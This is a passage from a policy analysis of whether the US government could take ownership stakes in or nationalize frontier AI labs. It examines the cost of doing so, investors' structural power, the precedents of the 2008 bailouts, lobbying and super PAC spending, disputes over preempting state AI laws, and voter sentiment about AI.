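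The government could gain control of a lab by converting federal aid into shares if the lab were close to bankruptcy. The shares would then be cheap, and the government could demand a majority of them in return for a loan or a guarantee. If the lab could still raise money privately, a controlling share would require hundreds of billions of dollars in federal aid, which Congress would have to appropriate.

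The administration has shown that it can also demand something in return for granting permission. AMD and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, according to Tom's Hardware. The government received no shares in that deal, but a lab that needs official approval to release its best model is in a similar position.

### A gift under pressure

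Altman suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper, to give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use their products. The paper was vague about who would pay, leaving policymakers and companies to work out how to "seed" the fund.

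By early June, senior officials had held preliminary talks with large AI companies about the companies voluntarily giving up some shares, NOTUS found, and the returns might go to American households as a dividend. In the same week, Sanders announced his 50 per cent tax. Altman then sought a private meeting with him, Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported for the Associated Press. On 5 June, Trump told journalists on Air Force One that a stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and "would be a beautiful thing". Supporters of the idea in the industry had a stake of 1 to 5 per cent in mind, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

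Other companies were less keen. Trump said he had been speaking to the major AI firms about a partnership, but the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reported that this surprised several of them. A source told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the administration. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea, and that new export controls on Anthropic's latest models could make a planned meeting with a dozen or more chief executives tense.

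In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5 per cent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The same stake would be worth $62.5 billion at the November valuation. OpenAI's executives wanted Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies to contribute 5 per cent each to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any of the other companies would agree. Axios called the conversations "very preliminary".

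OpenAI had an obvious reason to want the administration's goodwill. The news came six days after Washington delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware, and the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the labs want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their trouble making a profit. Sanders's bill must also have made 5 per cent look small. But Altman had been making the suggestion since early 2025, well before the bill or the delay, so pressure cannot be the whole explanation.

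A gift of shares might even reduce the government's control. A 5 per cent stake would not let the government elect a board or block a decision, and it might make the government a weaker regulator. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told NOTUS that the government might become less willing to enforce safety rules if doing so lowered the value of its own investment. Morin argues that ethics rules in other regulated industries are meant to prevent exactly this kind of large voluntary transfer from a company to its regulator.

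The offer also faces legal obstacles. Federal agencies generally need permission from Congress to accept gifts, and once money reaches the Treasury, only Congress can decide how to spend it. Axios expects a deal with the labs to require an act of Congress, whereas the administration relied on the CHIPS Act for its Intel stake. Other countries might also demand similar stakes as a condition of access to their markets, Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CTV News.

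A few days after the offer became public, Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, said she would give $320 million of her own shares to investment accounts that the administration had set up for children. *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that about two million children would each get one share. This avoids the problem of federal ownership, since the children own the stock and the government gets no votes. Axios had mentioned the same accounts as a possible place to put OpenAI's shares.

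In the autumn, Trump was still considering government stakes in the labs. By late October the federal government held shares in about 40 companies (Ehsan 2026, *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*). Anthropic's stock market listing in November has probably made it harder for the company to give the government shares, because its directors would now have to justify the donation to thousands of outside shareholders, any of whom could sue. OpenAI is still private, so it has fewer people to persuade.

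No board would willingly give away control of a successful company. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, dismissed the proposed gift as "tip money" and told NOTUS that the government should force the companies to give up 50 per cent. A president could try to do that without a new law, for example by refusing to let a lab release its models until it handed over a majority of its shares. In disputes over land, the Supreme Court has ruled that officials may not demand property in return for a building permit unless the demand is related to the harm the building would do. A lab could argue that the same principle protects it. But the lab would have to sue, and a company that depends on the government for its next approval might prefer to settle, as Intel did.

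### Paying for a lab after the transfer

The cost objection is therefore strong against a purchase at market price but much weaker against acquisition in general. Congress could take half of every frontier lab without appropriating any money if the courts accepted the stock tax as a tax. The objection still has some force because the labs would need money afterwards, and taking shares without payment could make that money harder to raise.

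Under the Sanders bill, a company that issued new shares would have to give the government an equal number, so that the public stake stayed at half. In effect, the government would own half of every dollar that new investors put in. If the rule had applied when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, about $40 billion in value would have passed from private shareholders to the government. The rule would also cover shares that a lab gives its employees, making it more expensive to pay researchers in stock.

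Investors would want a much lower price on these terms, and some would refuse to invest at all. The government could exempt new shares from the tax, but then its stake would shrink with every round of fundraising, and a lab could regain its independence by issuing enough new shares. The bill also bars the fund from rescuing an insolvent AI company, so if private investment stopped, Congress would have to vote separately to replace it or let the lab fail. OpenAI alone could need between $44 billion and $177 billion a year.

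## Government dependence on private investment

A takeover that frightened investors could damage the whole economy as well as the lab. Private companies pay for nearly all of the data centres, chips and power supply that American AI uses. If they stopped spending, voters would blame the government for the lost growth and the fall in share prices. Political scientists call this influence structural power. Businesses have it even when no one lobbies, because governments depend on private investment. It may protect the labs better than their lobbyists do, but it disappears when investors have already lost faith in a company.

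### Why governments defer to investors

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments depend on private investment. Executives decide how many people to hire and what to build, and their decisions largely determine whether a country prospers, but voters hold the government responsible for unemployment and inflation. Since officials can't order a company to invest, they have to offer inducements, such as tax breaks and subsidies. Blokland explains in *Politics is no Match for Business* that Lindblom thought any official who understood this would defer to business without having to be "bribed, duped, or pressured". Lindblom thought companies sometimes failed to get their way, but he expected recession or stagnation when the inducements were too small.

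Lindblom added in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that the punishment is automatic. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) illustrates this with a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight and causes mass unemployment. The employers who cut jobs need not want to punish anyone. Similarly, a pension fund might sell its Nvidia shares after a nationalization vote just because it expected Nvidia to sell fewer chips.

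The sociologist Fred Block described the mechanism in more detail in his 1977 essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, which Jacobin has reprinted. Block distinguished the owners of capital from the "state managers" who run the government. State managers need a healthy economy because it provides tax revenue and because voters turn against them in a slump. Since private owners decide most investment, they have a collective veto over policy. Block thought they used it without planning to, through what he called business confidence, the sum of many separate judgements about whether a country is a safe place to invest.

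Block described what happens when a left-wing government attempts major reforms, drawing partly on Salvador Allende's Chile. Speculators sell the currency and prices rise. The government responds with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange, which give companies more reason to stop investing. Unemployment grows, and the government either abandons its reforms or loses power. He considered lobbying and campaign donations secondary, "the icing on the cake". His scenario fits the United States less well than Chile, because the US government borrows in its own currency and foreigners have often bought dollars in a crisis.

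*Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) examines the theory that governments depend on private investment, using a formal model, and finds the dependence weaker than many people supposed. In the model, with the right taxes and transfers, private investment can continue under virtually any division of consumption between workers and owners.

A tax on the profits that owners withdraw from a business does not weaken their incentive to reinvest if they expect the rate to stay the same. Suppose an owner has $100 of profit, can earn 10 per cent by reinvesting it for a year, and pays a 40 per cent tax on withdrawals. The owner can take $60 now or $66 next year, so waiting still earns 10 per cent, as it would without the tax. But if the owner expects the tax to rise to 70 per cent next year, waiting would leave only $33, and the owner would do better to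 take the $60 now.

Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that governments may depend on investors mainly while a policy is expected but not yet in force. A policy that would not harm investment once in force can still reduce it while investors wait. Nationalization could therefore do the most damage to investment during the months or years when Congress debates a bill. A sudden takeover would avoid that delay, but it would make investors in the other labs wonder whether theirs was next.

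Investors have shown little fear of a takeover so far. Anthropic's record share sale in November came after Senator Sanders had introduced his bill and Trump had talked of government stakes. Investors must have thought a takeover unlikely, or expected good terms if one happened. The sale is weak evidence of how they would react to a bill that was likely to pass.

### How much growth depends on AI

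The damage from a halt in AI investment would depend on how much that investment contributes to the economy, which economists dispute. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). They made up only 4 per cent of GDP, but spending on them was rising very fast. Furman thought interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the AI boom, and guessed that growth elsewhere could have made up about half of the lost growth.

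Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39 per cent of growth in the third quarter of 2025 to AI-related investment, according to Gizmodo. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026), two of the bank's researchers, expected AI to require substantial further investment as more people used it. R Street, a free-market think tank that opposes public ownership, cites the bank's finding that AI has added more to growth than information technology did in the dot-com boom. In the same article, *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, it calls private AI spending "a massive private sector stimulus program".

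Jan Hatzius, chief economist of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, put AI investment's contribution to US GDP growth in 2025 at "basically zero". In an interview that Futurism quotes, he explained that the United States imports most AI equipment. GDP counts only domestic production, so when a company buys $1 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion and net exports fall by the same amount. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* suggests that this view may have become the consensus among better-informed observers, but argues that it is incomplete.

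A more recent estimate falls between these positions. Three economists at the Federal Reserve Board calculated that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to annualized growth of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, a little over a third of the total. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) notes that the contribution would have been larger without imports, since net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points.

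US investment in AI is close to $600 billion this year. If it fell by half, spending would drop by about 0.9 per cent of GDP, or about 0.45 per cent after subtracting imports, if they made up half of the spending. The figure after imports is a better guide to the government's risk, because a halt in American data centre construction would put some people out of work in Taiwan instead of the United States. Either loss would slow growth noticeably, but neither would be enough to cause a recession at the growth rate of early 2026.

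Falling share prices could add to the damage, because millions of Americans hold shares in companies with large AI businesses through their retirement accounts, and people who feel poorer tend to spend less. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight such technology companies (Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta and Micron) make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. That figure overstates the market's dependence on AI, because Apple earns most of its money from phones and Amazon has a huge retail business.

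OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the eight, and neither employs many people for its size. Their structural power comes mostly from their suppliers and from investors' fear that the government would not stop at one company. A president who took over OpenAI but honoured its contracts for chips and data centres might do the economy little harm. Taking over Google DeepMind would be riskier because it would mean breaking up Alphabet, which many Americans own through their pensions.

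### The investor's decision and the compensation dilemma

A simple model shows how the risk of a takeover affects investment. Suppose a data centre costs K to build. It will be worth V if the government leaves it in private hands, and the government will pay C if it takes it. If the chance of a takeover is q, a risk-neutral investor goes ahead when

(1 − q)V + qC ≥ K.

When a project's private value V is more than its cost K, and the government's payment C is less than K, investors stop investing once the probability of a takeover q passes (V − K)/(V − C). With a cost of 100, a private value of 130 and a payment of 60, this threshold is 30/70, or about 43 per cent. With a payment of 130, the investor loses nothing in a takeover and always invests. The table shows other cases for a project that costs 100.

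| Value if left private | Payment if taken | Investment stops once the chance of takeover passes |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0 | 23% |
| 130 | 60 | 43% |
| 130 | 80 | 60% |
| 130 | 100 or more | never |
| 105 | 60 | 11% |
| 200 | 60 | 71% |

Investment would therefore shrink gradually as the threat of nationalization grew. Companies would first cancel projects that were barely worth building and keep the most promising ones. The table also suggests that the government could keep investors by refunding their costs, even if it paid them less than market value.

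That is too optimistic for AI start-ups, because most of the money that investors put into risky companies is lost and a few successes have to make up for it. A start-up that costs 100, has a 13 per cent chance of being worth 1,000 and is otherwise worth nothing is worth 130 on average, like the data centre. If the government takes only successful companies and pays 200 for each, investors get back twice what they put into those companies, but they will still refuse to fund such start-ups once the chance of a successful company being taken passes 29 per cent. Governments are much more likely to want a lab that has succeeded than one that has failed, so refunding costs would not be enough.

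If the government pays market value for the labs, investors have little to fear, but OpenAI alone would cost about $1.25 trillion. Investors would withhold money from the next project if the government paid much less, as it would with a stock tax like the one in the Sanders bill. In our example, the tax would leave the owners of a company worth 130 with 65, and investment would stop once the chance of the tax passed 46 per cent.

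The constitutional right to just compensation should reassure investors, but it may not protect them completely, because talk of a takeover can reduce a lab's share price long before the government acts. When American courts value land that the government takes, they normally ignore any loss of value caused by the government's own project. This rule would be much harder to apply to an AI lab, whose share price might also have fallen because a rival had released a better model.

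A government that no longer needs new private money can escape the dilemma. Investors can't take back money they have already spent, and a finished data centre will keep running under a new owner. Oil-producing countries could seize wells that foreign companies had drilled and go on pumping for years. An AI lab is harder to exploit this way, because its models and chips go out of date quickly and it needs constant investment to keep up. The government could provide the money itself, but Congress would have to appropriate it.

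Control without ownership can also deter investors. If a licensing agency delayed new models so often that a project costing 100 was worth only 95, nobody would build it, even with no chance of a takeover. The structural objection therefore applies to both severe regulation and nationalization. But a government that restricts a lab can restore the company's value by giving it large contracts or protecting it from competitors. Defence contractors accept heavy official interference because the Pentagon is such a valuable customer.

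In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) treats fear of expropriation as a problem that labs and governments should plan for. He proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and let investors around the world buy shares. American leaders would pledge not to nationalize the companies or impose confiscatory taxes, and ideally write those pledges into laws and treaties. The companies could keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad, so that an American seizure would not capture everything. They would also want politically influential people as shareholders, since those people would have their own money to protect.

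His most unusual suggestion is a remote kill switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to data centres in the United States, which would stop working if too few messages arrived. No country could shut them down alone, but a large enough group could if the US government broke its promises to investors.

Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be more vulnerable to nationalization than defence firms, which have protected themselves with lobbying, jobs for former officials and factories in important political districts. An AGI company might make enormous profits, employ few people and be blamed for job losses elsewhere. In the model, his measures would reduce the chance of a takeover or increase what investors could recover, but some might have the opposite effect. A president who regarded AI as a weapon would be unlikely to let foreign governments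 switch off American data centres, and an attempt to move the best models abroad could provoke the seizure it was meant to prevent. A pledge against nationalization would be less provocative, but a later Congress could repeal it.

### When investors have already left

Block thought the investors' veto fails in major wars, depressions and periods of postwar reconstruction. In a war, the government controls the movement of capital, military production keeps the economy busy, and a company that held back investment would look unpatriotic. In a depression, companies have already stopped investing, so threatening to withhold investment has little effect, and voters want the government to revive the economy. He expected the veto to return as the economy recovered.

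A government that depends on an industry may take it over to prevent its collapse. The United States did this several times during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009.

| Company | Government's position | Public money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG (insurance), 2008 | 79.9% of the company, later 92% | Up to $182 billion committed | Sold its last shares in 2012, with an overall gain of about $23 billion |
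| General Motors (cars), 2009 | 60.8% of the reorganized company | About $50 billion | Sold its last shares in 2013, with a loss of more than $10 billion |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (mortgages), 2008 | Legal control, plus the right to buy 79.9% of each for almost nothing | About $191 billion drawn | Received about $300 billion in dividends by 2019 |

AIG and General Motors were formally nationalized, whereas with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac the government came closer to taking control without ownership. A federal agency took charge of them through conservatorship, a legal procedure for running a troubled company, and replaced their chief executives. The Treasury had the right to acquire most of their ordinary shares but did not use it, and investors continued to trade the shares. The arrangement was supposed to be temporary, but the agency was still in charge seventeen years later.

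Officials found most of the money without a new vote on each company. The Federal Reserve rescued AIG with its emergency lending powers. Congress had authorized help for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac only weeks before the government took control. A rescue bill for the car companies failed in the Senate in December 2008, so President George W. Bush lent them money from the fund that Congress had created for banks.

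The same route would be harder today. A 2010 law prevents the Federal Reserve from using its emergency powers to save a single company, so an administration that wanted to rescue OpenAI would probably have to ask Congress or find money in an existing programme. The companies rescued in 2008 and 2009 also had stronger claims to help. AIG had insured large amounts of the banks' investments, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about half of American mortgages, and the collapse of General Motors would have put hundreds of thousands of people out of work. OpenAI's failure would hurt its investors and suppliers, but its customers could switch to Anthropic or Google.

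These rescues were also a different kind of nationalization from the one Aschenbrenner predicted. President Barack Obama said he had no interest in running General Motors, and the Treasury left most business decisions to the company's new board. The government wanted a working company it could sell. If it rescued an AI lab for the same reason, it might own the lab without directing its research.

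Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, want the government to keep the labs permanently. Their August 2026 essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argues that the two companies may be useful to the public but worthless to shareholders. A frontier model is expensive to train and goes out of date within months. Competing models are so similar that companies have to keep prices low, and Chinese developers give away models only a few months behind the best American ones.

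If investors abandoned the companies, Schneier and Sanders would divide each one in two. National laboratories would develop the models under congressional oversight, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. They think public labs could publish more of their work, avoid advertising and save energy by not duplicating one another's training runs. Under their plan, the government would pay no windfall to investors or executives and would bring researchers' salaries into line with the civil service.

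Their plan avoids the compensation dilemma, because a bankrupt company's shares are worth little and the investors a takeover might scare off would already have left. But a public lab would still need new money every year, and civil service pay would make it hard to keep researchers whom Google or Meta wanted to hire. The essay's financial premise has also looked weaker since November, when investors valued both companies at more than $1 trillion.

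R Street opposes public stakes partly because it expects them to lead to bailouts. If the government owned part of a lab, lenders would assume that it would rescue the company, so they would monitor the company's spending less carefully. Managers could then take bigger risks at taxpayers' expense. R Street cites the precedent of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the US government rescued even though their debt explicitly stated that the government did not guarantee it.

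The investment model gives the same result. Suppose a project costs 100 to build but would be worth only 90 in private hands, so investors would normally reject it. If the government would pay 110 to take it over, investors would fund this otherwise unprofitable project once they thought the chance of a takeover exceeded 50 per cent.

Schneier and Sanders partly avoid this problem by refusing to pay shareholders. But lenders and suppliers might still count on a rescue if they expected a public lab to honour the old company's debts. AIG's trading partners received full value on contracts that would have been worth much less in a bankruptcy, while General Motors' bondholders lost most of their money. A promised rescue would encourage more risk-taking if the government followed the AIG example than if it followed the General Motors one.

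The argument about bailouts became public in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" for its data centre financing and then withdrew the remark. Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. A year later the question was still open. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, published in the conservative magazine The New American on 1 November, Kyrylenko (2026) warned that government stakes would concentrate more power in Washington.

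Sacks's reply is convincing if one lab fails because its competitors are better, but less so if investors lose faith in AI as a whole and several labs run out of money together. Google would probably survive because of its search business, and it could buy a failed rival's models and hire its researchers cheaply. The government might then have to choose between letting Google absorb OpenAI and taking OpenAI over.

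## The technology industry's political influence

Companies also influence governments on purpose, by lobbying officials, paying for election campaigns and placing people in office. Political scientists call this instrumental power. The objection is that the technology industry opposes nationalization and has enough instrumental power to stop it. The industry is rich and well connected, but its members disagree about almost everything short of a full takeover. They have also been better at blocking bills in Congress than at passing their own, and blocking bills would do little to stop a president who acted without Congress.

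### Lobbying and election money

Eight of the largest technology, social media and AI companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from all AI-related work that year, a record. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

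AI companies' political spending is small compared with what they have at stake. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, Quartz reports. A thousandth of OpenAI's November valuation is $1.25 billion, about sixteen times what AI groups spent on the 2026 congressional elections. If a nationalization bill looked likely to pass, the companies could afford to spend far more than they do now to fight it.

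Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. In June, *Washington wants to scrutinize the AI industry* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reported plans to spend at least $265 million on the midterms. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two totals probably differ in scope, since the lower one excludes state elections and Meta alone had set aside $65 million for state politicians, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Some of the money also went unspent. Leading the Future, the largest network, started with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left.

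Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules in place of state laws. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. The table shows some races in which AI money was prominent, using figures from Stan and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

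| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
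| Colorado 8th District, House | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

More than a quarter of all the AI money spent on congressional races went to the New York primary. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future wanted to defeat him as a warning to others. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The November losses are weak evidence that AI money hurts a candidate. Republicans did badly nearly everywhere. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Most of the losing candidates in these races would have struggled anyway. The networks also mostly avoided close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election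 races by late October.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency groups give money to candidates who are sure to win, both to reward loyal politicians and to improve the groups' own success rate. Gratitude from fifty safe members could help an industry block a bill more than one extra seat would. But a super PAC also relies on politicians being afraid of it, and they have less reason to be afraid after the November midterms. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

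One advertisement came close to the subject of public ownership. In Kansas a conservative AI group warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would try to regulate AI "for their benefit", White reports. AI groups spent only $81,000 on the race, and their candidate lost, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-funded campaign against nationalization would do.

### Careers in companies and government

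The industry has also had its own people in government. David Sacks was a venture capitalist before he became Trump's AI adviser. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, was managing partner of Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, was a senior executive at Uber. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Kupor and Michael are vice-chairs of the AI task force that Trump set up in October.

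National security officials have also moved to AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at Joe Biden's National Security Council. In 2025 the Army made four technology executives, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta, part-time lieutenant colonels.

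These connections help companies get officials to listen to them, and officials who have worked in venture capital are unlikely to propose seizing start-ups. But the connections could also make a takeover easier, because the government would know whom to contact and how the labs work. Former executives also do not defend every company. Michael, for example, was prominent in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An official might favour government pressure on one lab if it helped another that his former colleagues had invested in.

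### Where companies disagree

The owners of the labs almost certainly oppose formal nationalization, at least if they would be paid less than the market price. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors that some proposed laws could nationalize frontier AI systems or force companies to shut them down. The warning confirms that Anthropic regards nationalization as a threat to its shareholders. It is not a forecast, because investors can sue over omissions and companies therefore list even remote dangers in a prospectus.

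An AI executive can sensibly offer the government a small stake, as OpenAI has with 5 per cent, and still fight a demand for half the company. If a company gives the government 5 per cent of its shares, the remaining owners gain as long as the partnership raises the company's value by at least 5.3 per cent. Faster approval of new models, or a belief among lenders that the government would not let the company fail, could easily raise it that much. If the government takes half the shares, the company's value has to double before the owners break even.

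A government partnership that helped OpenAI might hurt its rivals. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, Anthropic would have to seek approval for its models from a shareholder in its main competitor. Anthropic would then have good reason to oppose the partnership or ask for one of its own.

Chipmakers and cloud companies have their own interests. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and it benefited when the White House reversed a ban on selling advanced chips there. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on those sales, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls among the main subjects of its lobbying. A nationalized OpenAI would still need Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's data centres, so Nvidia would have less to lose than OpenAI's shareholders, though it might worry that a government owner would demand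 lower prices. Microsoft would lose more than Nvidia, because it owns a large part of OpenAI as well as renting computers to it.

The industry would be more united against some proposals than others. The Sanders bill would take half of Nvidia and of the large cloud businesses along with the labs, so nearly all of them have a reason to fight it. If the government moved against only one lab and paid the lab's suppliers on time, the other companies might not object much.

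Companies that disagree about regulation can still agree on limiting the government's power to stop them. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would require outside experts to assess frontier models. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and immediate danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing $1 billion of damage, in one of a few named ways. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including California's main AI safety law. Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than a bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. Anthropic, which funds candidates who favour regulation, thus shared at least one aim with Leading the Future.

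### The fight over state AI laws

One of the industry's main aims since 2025 has been to get Congress to override state AI laws. Large technology companies strongly supported the first big attempt, according to Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes*. The table lists the main attempts and their status at the end of November 2026.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
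| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI regulation, inside a budget bill | The House passed the bill 215–214, and the Senate removed the ban 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Override attached to the annual defence bill | Congressional leaders left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order telling the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court | In force, but no state law has been struck down |
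| March 2026 | White House proposal for a national standard | Not enacted |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules can override conflicting state laws | Still a proposal |
| 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill from both parties | Before the House, with changes under way |

The 99–1 vote against the ban on state AI regulation overstates the Senate's opposition. Several senators had supported a version of it until a compromise collapsed the day before, and they had no reason to defend the ban once it was sure to fail. Still, the industry lost in a Republican-controlled Congress. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general had opposed the ban because it would have taken away their powers, and lobbyists could not easily overcome their influence.

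The executive order substituted for the law that Congress would not pass. It directed a new group of government lawyers to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued throughout that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes his campaign and notes that none of the administration's moves is a statute.

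The companies did better in Colorado, which had passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued to stop it. Before any court ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on notifying people. Butler's group said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The litigation and the prospect of more federal pressure may have achieved what a vote in Congress did not, though Colorado's politicians had doubts about the original law from the start.

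Negotiations in Congress have moved away from the industry's position. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers only for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the election, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one. That would remove much of the benefit for companies, which would still have to meet the strictest state's rules.

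This record is a poor guide to a vote on nationalization, because the industry was trying to pass a law and would now be trying to block one. A bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. When companies have needed Congress to do nothing, they have usually succeeded. In September, for example, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

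If Congress considered the Sanders bill next year, the industry could block it more easily than its supporters could pass it. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. Since the bill is a tax, they could try reconciliation, which takes a simple majority. But reconciliation rules exclude provisions with little effect on the budget, which might rule out the public's votes and board seats. Trump could then veto whatever passed. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The companies would have to persuade only the president, or a third of one chamber.

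It is harder to say how much of the industry's success comes from lobbying. Trump wanted American AI companies to grow quickly anyway, which makes their lobbyists look more powerful than they are. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) found that the White House's wish to see the labs succeed had largely drowned out discussion of regulating them.

### What happens when voters pay attention

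In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers an explanation of when business wins political disputes. He studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target company's managers. The rules mattered a great deal to managers and workers, but most voters ignored them. Culpepper found that the rules in all four countries broadly followed what organized managers wanted.

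Culpepper thought the managers won because politicians had no reason to learn the subject themselves. They relied on companies for expertise and often left the details to committees full of business people. Campaign donations mattered much less. Once the public becomes interested, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and deferring to its experts becomes risky. He contrasted takeover law with executive pay, which is just as technical but makes people angry, and managers have had more trouble keeping governments out of it.

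AI had become a prominent political issue by November 2026. In an NBC exit poll for that month's midterms, 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026). Gallup found that 70 per cent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their area, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026). On election day, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

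The exit poll probably exaggerates AI's importance. Pollsters named the subject instead of asking voters what was on their minds, and they combined AI with data centres, which people may dislike because of the effect on their electricity bills. Someone who votes against a nearby data centre may have no opinion about who should own OpenAI. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) observes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign.

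Politicians have still noticed the mood. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that Congress would have to "plant new forests" to print its subpoenas. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) also lists inquiries that other Democrats have announced into AI companies, data centres and the industry's links with the White House.

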